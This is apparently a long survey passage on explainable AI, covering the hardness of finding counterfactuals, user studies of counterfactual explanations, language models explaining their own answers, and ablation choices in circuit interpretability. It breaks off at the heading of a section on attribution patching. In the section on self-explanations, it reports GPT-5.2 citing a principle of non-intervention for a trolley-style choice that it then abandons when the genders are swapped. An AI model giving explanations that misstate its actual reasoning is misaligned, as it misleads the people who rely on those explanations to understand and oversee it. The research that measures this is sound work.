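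The proof uses 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". Artelt and colleagues turn the list into a network whose output is 0 if all the conditions hold and at least M if any fails. The counterfactual's target output is 0.

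If the conditions can all hold at once, some input has no output error, and its objective is only its distance from the original. Any input that breaks a condition has an objective of at least M². Suppose the largest possible distance is 20 and an algorithm guarantees a result whose objective is at most 1,000 times the best. That objective is then at most 20,000. With M = 143, any input that breaks a condition has an objective of at least 20,449, so the algorithm has to return an input that satisfies them all and would therefore solve 3-SAT. The same argument applies to any weaker guarantee if M is large enough.

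In this construction, it is hard to find any input with the target output, let alone the nearest one. A bank usually has records of approved applicants, so it already knows some inputs that lead to approval. If there are 20 yes-or-no features, an approved applicant differs from a refused one in at most 20 of them, and the nearest counterfactual differs in at least one. The bank can therefore always offer a counterfactual with at most 20 times the smallest number of changes. This guarantee is weak, but far better than the theorem might suggest is possible.

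### What the hardness results leave open

These hardness results matter only if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Many researchers also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", Computational Complexity blog, 2026). According to Scott Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time for n variables grows roughly like exp(n/√log(n)). This is slower than exponential growth but much faster than any polynomial.

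NP-hardness is therefore still a reason to doubt that a polynomial algorithm exists, but no longer a reason to think the running time must be exponential. The practical gain for counterfactuals may be small, since √log(n) is only about 2.1 for 100 variables and 3.7 for a million (using natural logarithms and ignoring constants). Translating a counterfactual search into 3-SAT also adds variables to describe the network's arithmetic, and with enough of them the new algorithm could be slower than trying every input.

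Much less is known about continuous features, such as income, because most of the proofs assume features with a few separate values. The type of feature can affect how hard the problem is. For models that classify an input by its nearest training cases, the nearest counterfactual can be found in polynomial time with continuous features and Euclidean distance, but the problem is NP-complete if the distance is the total absolute change or if the features have only two values. For gradient searches on neural networks, there is generally no theorem showing how far the result is from the nearest counterfactual.

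The theorems describe the worst case. A bank's trained network may be much easier to search than one designed to encode a 3-SAT problem, and Artelt and colleagues call for more research on average cases. They also suggest looking for counterfactuals with reasonable properties rather than the best one, since imperfect searches often give useful answers. An applicant who could gain approval by earning 5,200 dollars more loses little if the search misses an option that requires 5,000. An auditor who has to rule out a hidden shortcut, however, needs a proof, and may have to ask the bank to use a model for which a proof is feasible, such as a single decision tree.

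## Do counterfactual explanations help people understand a model?

Researchers often defend counterfactual explanations by pointing to how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* drew on more than 250 publications and was perhaps what convinced the field, according to *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021). Its central point was that why-questions compare what happened with an alternative. *Explainable AI* (2017), following Lipton, adds that such questions are often easier to answer because the answer needs only the difference between two cases, not every cause of the event. For example, "You would have got the loan with $5,000 more income" states one such difference.

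People also imagine alternatives when they judge causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, describe an experiment about a runner who takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and then loses a race. People blamed the painkiller more when the runner could have taken one without side effects than when the alternative also caused fatigue.

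This evidence concerns everyday events, so it can't show that a particular counterfactual teaches anyone how a model works. In *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the psychologist Ruth Byrne warns that some counterfactuals help people understand more than others. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Byrne's *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it.

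### Four outcomes to measure

An explanation could help someone in at least four ways. It could satisfy them, increase their trust in the model, help them predict what the model will do next, or help them make better decisions. Ratings can measure satisfaction, but what people do is a better measure of the other three. For example, in the experiments in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants first rate how helpful the explanations of an AI's decisions are, then predict the AI's decisions on new cases without explanations.

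These outcomes do not always improve together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes two earlier studies. In one, counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not make people's predictions significantly more accurate than simpler explanations did. In the other, by Wang and Yin, they improved accuracy but did not reliably increase confidence.

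### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an early test of how well people could predict a model's output, and collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

The students took two kinds of test. In forward simulation, they studied examples of the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half of the alterations changed the output, so guessing would give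 50% accuracy. Without explanations, the students' average accuracy was 69.7% in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test.

One kind of explanation was a counterfactual, which showed a series of edits leading to an input with the opposite output. The others were LIME, rules that nearly guarantee the output (Anchor), a similar known case (a prototype), and a combination of all four. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the students' accuracy and how the students rated it from 1 to 7.

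| Explanation | Personal records, both tests | Film reviews, both tests | Counterfactual test, both kinds of data | Mean rating, personal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 5.3 | −1.9 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| LIME | 11.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Rules | 5.0 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 1.7 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Combination | 0.3 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's gain on personal records and the prototype's gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect of counterfactuals. The 95% confidence interval for their effect in the counterfactual test ran from about −9 to +14 points. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly predicted the model's outputs better. The combined explanation had the second-highest rating on personal records but hardly changed students' accuracy there.

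A counterfactual may be little help in predicting the effect of a different change. For example, the model labelled one film review positive. The review called the film "bittersweet", "simple in form" and "rich with human events". The students had to predict the label if "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The counterfactual explanation showed one way to make the label negative, which was to change "bittersweet" to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique". The students could not easily tell whether the version they were judging differed from the original in the same important ways.

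### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual that gives a range for each feature describes more of the model's behaviour than one that gives single values. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of an AI. Each participant saw the AI's estimates with no explanation, with SHAP scores, with a single counterfactual that would lower the estimate by 50,000, or with a counterfactual that gave ranges.

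For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's estimate and any explanation before estimating the true price. Ranges reduced their errors by 0.164 standard deviations on a transformed scale compared with no explanation (p < 0.05). The reductions with single counterfactuals (0.123, p = 0.079) and SHAP (0.097, p = 0.163) were not statistically significant. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues call ranges clearly superior. Ranges therefore seem slightly better than no explanation, but it is unclear whether they are better than single counterfactuals.

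For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's answer before seeing either. None of the explanations made them significantly better at predicting the AI's answer, even though they had already seen many examples. Ranges may have helped people use an estimate they were shown, but not predict what the AI would estimate for another house.

Finally, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. People who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, but the difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Choosing the AI was usually sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. However, the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so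 the study cannot show whether ranges would also lead people to trust a bad model.

Counterfactuals can also confuse people. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the explanation less well than those who saw feature-based explanations (z = −3.018, p = 0.015). They also reported understanding the AI's information less well than those who saw it without any explanation (p = 0.039). The illusion of explanatory depth can distort such self-reports. However, six participants found the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

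### How often researchers test their methods on people

Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and reported that researchers had tested only 21% of them on people, although elsewhere the review gives the number as 25. User studies had compared only seven with another method. Most of the published tests found some improvement over giving no explanation, but many had few participants or used inappropriate statistics.

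More recent figures do not suggest much improvement. Röber and colleagues cite a 2023 paper for the claim that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method include any user evaluation. This is hard to reconcile with the 21% in the earlier review. In that review, 7% was the share of methods compared with another method in tests on people, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. The number of methods has grown to more than several hundred, according to the psychology review *Imaginative Thought*.

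Without user tests, researchers rely on calculated measures, such as the distance between the counterfactual and the original input. People's preferences match these measures only loosely. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the counterfactual closest to the original input in 63.81% of cases. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared a wide set of standard measures with people's ratings on three datasets and found correlations that were generally weak and varied strongly between datasets.

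Changing as few features as possible may not be best. Keane and colleagues describe experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features well above those that changed only one. However, these experiments measured preference, and people could still learn more about the model from a counterfactual they like less.

### Mistaking a prediction for a cause

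Changing a model's input is different from changing the world, as discussed in the first section. People use counterfactuals to think about causes, so they may miss this distinction when they read a counterfactual about a model. Tešić and Hahn tested this by asking 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine facts about employees, including whether they had an advanced degree, wore expensive clothes or owned an office plant.

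One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI had used these facts to predict a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group learned the same and also received a counterfactual for each fact, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI would have predicted at least £30,000. All three groups then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly each fact was associated with a higher salary and whether they would recommend that Tom make the change.

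People who saw counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both). Their belief that the facts predict salary was not significantly stronger than the second group's (p = 0.36), so a difference in belief probably does not explain their advice. The effect was small, with the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation (η² = 0.03). It was absent for advanced degrees and employment sector, which people already thought worth changing.

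A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but warned some of them that AI systems learn correlations, which are not necessarily causes. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the warning lowered the recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the same level as among people who saw only the prediction. A bank could add a similar warning to its explanations.

### When a language model explains its own answer

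A language model can write a counterfactual explanation of its own prediction. If it predicts that a patient has a high risk of heart disease, a doctor can ask what would have to change for it to predict a low risk, and it might answer that the patient's blood pressure would have to be 110. The search programs in earlier sections run the model on each altered input, but a language model usually writes its answer without doing so. Researchers therefore give the altered input to the same model and see whether its prediction changes.

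People who check a model's counterfactual by giving it the altered input have to do so in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that a model's answer to the altered input depended heavily on whether the original answer and the request for a counterfactual were still in the conversation. In one example, a model had to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would become 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

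Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such counterfactuals are also close to the original input. They asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, to predict income, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run every model on every input and find the nearest counterfactual exactly.

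| Result | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed, income task, average of all models | 97.14% | 36.30% |
| Prediction changed, house prices, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 15.21% |
| Nearest counterfactual found, average of all models and tasks | 2.89% | 14.9% |

When the models were free to make any change, they often made a huge one. When asked how a house would have to differ for its predicted price to exceed $1.5 million, o3 set every feature to its largest permitted value in 46% of cases. Such an answer is correct but reveals almost nothing about where the prediction crosses that threshold. When the models had to make the smallest possible change, their explanations were usually wrong because the change was too small to produce the target prediction.

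Inconsistent predictions do not explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. The arithmetic was not too hard for the stronger models either, since o3 always picked the closest of four inputs. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no case where the model tried to predict its own response. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

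Larger models are better at editing ordinary text in ways that change their own answers. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to make small edits to film reviews and to short texts used in a test of logical inference. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, this share was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. The researchers could not check whether a smaller edit would have been enough, because nobody can try every possible review. The larger models' success is therefore compatible with the poor results on finding the nearest counterfactual.

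Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the words behind their answer before editing them. In 15 of 20 settings, this produced the edits that best matched the evidence people had marked as important, but it did not consistently make the edits more successful. For Qwen 2.5 32B on film reviews, the success rate fell from 92.0% to 82.4%, while for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 79.9% to 93.5%. An explanation can therefore look more reasonable to a person while describing the model less accurately.

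### Can a model's explanation help others predict it?

Self-explanations in ordinary prose can be useful even when a model cannot find its nearest counterfactual. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For each pair, other language models saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

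(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% closes 9 of the 30 percentage points left to reach 100%, or 30% of the gap. The measured shares ranged from 11% to 37% across models. Even a perfect explanation could not have closed the whole gap, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 77.8% and the measured share was 35.6%.

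About 5–15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not intervening. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models are an imperfect substitute for human readers in such tests because they can do the task without using the explanation. But *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested people, and self-explanations made them more accurate and more confident. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the altered questions.

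An investigator can edit the prompt and run the model again instead of asking the model why it did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that does this for unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

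The researchers then used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt not used in training, but did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted their behaviour from the same conversations. To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did.

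Mayne, Kang and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations. When they replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the measure of improvement fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The outside model in their test had not been trained on the behaviour of the model it was explaining, whereas in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment both models learned from the same data. A model may therefore start with some useful information about its own behaviour that another model can acquire through training.

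## What should replace an activation when a component is removed?

Removing a component inside a network raises the same problem as removing an input feature. The later stages of the network still require an input, so the researcher has to choose a value to replace the component's activation.

Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on another prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use a prompt that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, correctly continues it with "John". If the second "Mary" becomes "John", the correct continuation is "Mary". The two prompts match everywhere else, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. To measure the effect of one component, a researcher takes three steps:

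1. Run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and record the margin, which is the raw score for "John" minus the raw score for "Mary".
2. Run it on the altered ("corrupted") prompt and store the component's activation.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite the component's activation with the stored one, and record the new margin.

If the margin is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1 after the replacement, corrupting this component has produced 2 of the 6 points of difference between the prompts. The margin is a safer measure than the raw score for "John" alone because a shift common to all words cancels out in the margin. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that removing components can raise the raw scores of all words together.

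Researchers can also reverse the experiment by restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run. They call this denoising, and call corrupting an activation in the clean run noising. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. Let a and b now be the activations of two components, both equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

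| Output | Fall when one component is corrupted in the clean run | Rise when one component is restored in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| min(a + b, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| a × b | 1 | 0 |

If either component is enough, only denoising reveals them. If the output needs both, only noising does.

### Circuits

Most language models are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks are layers of neurons that process the information at each token. Every component reads from a running total and adds its output to it. A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections between them, said to carry out a particular behaviour, such as naming the right person in the example above.

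Researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a formula for the result. Let m be the average margin for the full model M, for the circuit C alone, or for the model with every component replaced (∅):

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

If the margin is 3 for the full model, 2.4 for the circuit alone and 0 with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.4/3 = 0.8. In a second test, the circuit is replaced and the rest of the model is kept. The same ratio should then be close to 0, because a high value means the remaining components can produce the behaviour without the circuit.

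Both tests depend on the replacement value, but keeping only the circuit usually means replacing far more activations than removing it does.

### Information removed and disturbance caused

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so later components may treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. To learn how much the model relies on a component, a researcher wants to measure the damage from deletion, but the experiment measures both kinds of damage together.

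| Replacement | Value used | Information removed | Possible disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything about the prompt | The component may never output 0 |
| Mean | Its average over many prompts | Everything about the prompt | The average may be a value it never takes |
| Resample | Its value on a randomly chosen prompt | Everything about the prompt | The value is real but may contradict the other activations |
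| Matched prompt | Its value on a corrupted version of the same prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | Usually smaller, because most of the prompt is unchanged |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest expected loss | Everything about the prompt | As small as possible for a value that ignores the prompt |

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) regards zero as poorly justified unless a unit is normally at zero. The mean can be just as unnatural. In an example Mueller takes from Neel Nanda, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a point they never reach. An activation resampled from another prompt avoids this problem, but one from a prompt about Alice and Tom may conflict with other activations that still represent Mary and John.

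Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's own method, replaces a component's activation with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with the activation set to a, M),

where the average is over prompts for the task and the loss L measures how far the altered predictions are from the model's original ones. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss. A randomly chosen replacement has the average loss of the constants it might take, and none of those constants does better than a*. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample replacement must therefore come from spoofing, because a* removes just as much information.

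Two small examples show the difference. In the loan network, the output is 1 − h, where the activation h measures the shortfall. Suppose h is 0 for half of the applicants and 1 for the rest. In another network, the output is z², where the activation z is −1 for half of the inputs and 1 for the rest, so the output is always 1. The table gives the average squared error after replacing h or z.

| Replacement | Output 1 − h | Output z² |
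|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 1 |
| Resample | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0 |

Losing the information in h increases the error by 0.25, so half of the damage from zero or resample replacement comes from spoofing. Losing the information in z does not increase the error, because the output never depended on the sign of z. Replacing z with zero or the mean still ruins the prediction, since z is never 0 in normal use.

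Li and Janson measured the same effect in GPT-2-small on prompts like the one about Mary and John. They replaced each attention head and MLP block in turn.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage, median component | Rank correlation with matched-prompt replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
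| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the damage from replacing the activation with zero and 67% of the damage from replacing it with the mean. Except with zero, the choice of replacement changed the order of the components less than the size of their effects.

Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They accept that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value may carry some information. When a test replaces thousands of activations, fitting a constant for each one to the task comes close to training a new model, which could make a circuit look more capable than it is.

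### How far the choice moves the results

Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2-small architecture, divided it into 46,080 components and identified the ones that contributed most to each prediction. The table shows the effect of removing these components, or of removing all the others, with three kinds of replacement for the removed activations.

| Replacement | Prediction changed when the circuit was removed | Prediction preserved when only the circuit was kept |
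|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

The results with all three replacements support the claim that the predictions need these components, but whether the components are enough by themselves depends heavily on the replacement. They look most sufficient when the replacement is zero, for a reason unrelated to the circuit. In this model, the contributions that push against the predicted word typically add up to 20 times the net contribution in its favour. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes these opposing contributions, so the predicted word's raw score can end up higher than in the full model.

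Oskin nevertheless used zero replacement in a separate search for the smallest set of components that could reproduce each prediction. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions for which the model produced the same word with nothing kept at that position. For the rest, a median of eight components was enough, while eight random components never reproduced the word in 115 predictions. Oskin also tried replacing the other components with a fixed linear estimate of what each layer normally adds. A simpler search then found sets of 18 components, compared with 16 using zeros, so a small set can be enough even when the surrounding activations look more normal.

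*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an even larger effect of the replacement value. The researchers found circuits for a task involving Python docstrings (short descriptions of functions) by replacing activations with their values on corrupted prompts. When they used mean activations instead, accuracy was 0.00 for the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 for the one in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that results become more sensitive to the replacement value as more connections are replaced.

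The choice of replacement can also determine whether a small effect appears. Makou and colleagues studied whether five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, use different circuits for rare and common words. The models had to copy from a random sequence. If the words A B C D had appeared earlier and A B C then appeared again, the correct next word was D. The researchers extracted circuits separately for four ranges of word frequency and for a mixture of all four.

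The circuits looked different, so Makou and colleagues tested whether the connections found in only one of the five conditions were specialised. They added these connections to the ones common to all five. If the added connections were specialised, accuracy should have risen more for words in the range they came from than for words in the other ranges. The table gives the rise for that range, followed by the average rise for the others. They call the first method resampling, but their replacement values come from matched corrupted prompts.

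| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 | 0.115 / 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

When removed activations were replaced with resampled values, the connections gave a small but statistically significant advantage to their own range in all five models (p ≤ 0.028). The advantage almost disappeared when the replacement was zero, and it was not significant in any model when the replacement was the mean (p ≥ 0.093). Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling produced the advantage.

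The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Zero replacement left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so any difference would have been hard to detect. Under mean replacement, the differences in those models were not significant, but they were larger than under resampling. Pythia-160M provides the clearest support, because it could still do the task under zero replacement and the two rises were equal. The paper's main conclusion, that the circuits do much the same job, does not depend on this comparison. Even under resampling, the added connections helped the other ranges 81–97% as much as their own.

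Researchers also have to decide how much of the model to replace. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, even those outside the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 0.85 compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections.

Some conclusions stay the same when the replacement changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. Removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks often hurt performance about as much as removing another task's circuit. With one method of finding circuits, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani replaced activations with zero, then repeated the experiments with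 the mean and reached the same conclusions. Their comparison may be less sensitive to the choice of replacement because it applies the same one to both circuits, so some of the disturbance cancels out.

### The case for the mean

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI defend mean replacement in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, setting every other unit to its mean over the training text. The circuit that closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it needs only 12 units and 9 connections.

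A stricter test, from a method called causal scrubbing, would let each supposedly irrelevant unit take any value it had during training. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass, but they argue that replacing a unit's value with its mean is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. An unnatural value matters only if the circuit depends on the replaced unit, and then it should harm performance much more often than help. They also removed each circuit from the full model and confirmed that performance on the task collapsed.

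Their argument fits Oskin's result for the mean, which preserved only 5% of predictions, but Oskin's result for zero shows that a replacement can also help by removing activity that opposes the prediction. A search for the smallest successful circuit may find such cases even if they are rare. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a related problem with zero replacement. In a Llama model with about 3 billion weights, keeping only a comparison set of attention heads often preserved accuracy better than keeping only the proposed circuit. But removing the comparison heads did much less damage than removing the circuit, so their success may have come from redundancy or from the absence of interfering heads. Running both tests makes such misleading successes easier to detect.

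Gao and colleagues also argue that patching between matched prompts can miss part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string. The paired prompts use the same variable name and differ only in how the program first defines the variable. As part of its calculation, the model copies the name to the end of the prompt. Because the name is the same in both prompts, patching the components that copy it changes nothing, and they appear irrelevant. Mean replacement removes the name, which shows that the model depends on those components.

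A researcher who only wants to know how the model distinguishes sets from strings may prefer matched prompts, which hold everything else constant. Studying the whole calculation also requires removing what the prompts have in common. A mean activation depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over many sentences about Mary, John and other people still carries the information that the next word should be a name, whereas an average over ordinary text mostly does not.

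### When another component takes over

Redundancy remains a problem even with a good replacement value. If a and b in the loan score min(a + b, 1) are activations, replacing them one at a time makes it seem that neither has any effect. Mueller describes the same failure with two neurons, either of which can bring a third close to its maximum value.

Mueller distinguishes cases in which two causes act at once from preemption, in which one cause stops another from having an effect. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's arrives. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken it. Similarly, some attention heads affect the output only after the researcher removes another head. Removing one head at a time misses these backup heads, and can make the main head look unimportant because a backup makes up for its loss.

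Preemption was already known in language models when Mueller wrote, but nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundant causes in a large one. Oskin has since found signs of redundancy in a small model. Searches for a sufficient set often found different sets when they started from different components, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no components in common. This shows that separate sets can produce the same word when Oskin sets everything else to zero, but not that they all do so in the unaltered model. Oskin also found that removing the strongest contributors lowered the predicted word's raw score by only 42–50% of the sum of their contributions, and the remaining components made up the rest.

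In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the best-known case of backup heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2-small uses three attention heads, called name movers, to help produce "Mary". The margin of "Mary" over "John" is 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

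Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each candidate's effect twice, once with the main heads S present and once with them removed:

score(u) = E(effect of removing u after S) − E(effect of removing u alone).

E measures the size of a change in the model's predictions. In the loan example, let S contain only the income activation. Removing savings alone changes the score by 0, but removing it after income changes the score by 1, so savings is a backup for income. A component that the model doesn't use has no effect in either case.

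Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the unaltered model is not always enough to make this distinction. At a = b = 1, savings has a gradient of 0 and no effect when removed alone. An irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and effect, so any score based only on these three quantities must be the same for both.

The search also takes fairly little compute. GPT-2-small has 141 attention heads besides the three name movers, so testing each one twice, with two shared reference runs, takes 284 runs per prompt. Testing every pair of its 144 heads would take 10,296 runs, and none of them would remove all three name movers together.

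To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads and checked where the eight known backups appeared. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Method | Success at finding the backups |
|---|---|
| Removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best score from the unaltered model | 0.665 |
| Best score using only the model without the name movers | 0.767 |
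| Change in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Change in effect after removing three other heads | 0.40 |

The last row averages 16 sets of three heads, which the researchers chose because removing them did about as much damage as removing the name movers. The low result suggests that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any disturbance of the same size.

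In another check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not compensate for the removal. The margin fell sharply. Adding these heads to the circuit reduced its incompleteness (the behaviour left after removing the circuit) from 0.47 to 0.24. In eight other models, the heads selected by the method completed circuits better than random sets of the same size.

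However, the method requires the researcher to know the main components already. If two unknown components are each enough for a behaviour, removing only one may have no visible effect, so the researcher doesn't know where to start. Mueller suggests also activating components on prompts where they are normally inactive, to see whether this produces the behaviour. In the loan example, restoring either income or savings when both are 0 raises the score to 1, so this test finds both without removing anything.

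## How accurate are gradient shortcuts to activation patching?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component on each prompt. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2-small, but the same model has on the order of 10,000 connections between components, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, when each neuron at each token of a 1,024-token prompt is a separate component. Even at 0.069 seconds per run, the time Liu and colleagues measured for a much smaller model, patching them all would take almost six years.

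Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effects of all these replacements from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, give both values of every activation. The backward pass gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation.

### The estimate and its error

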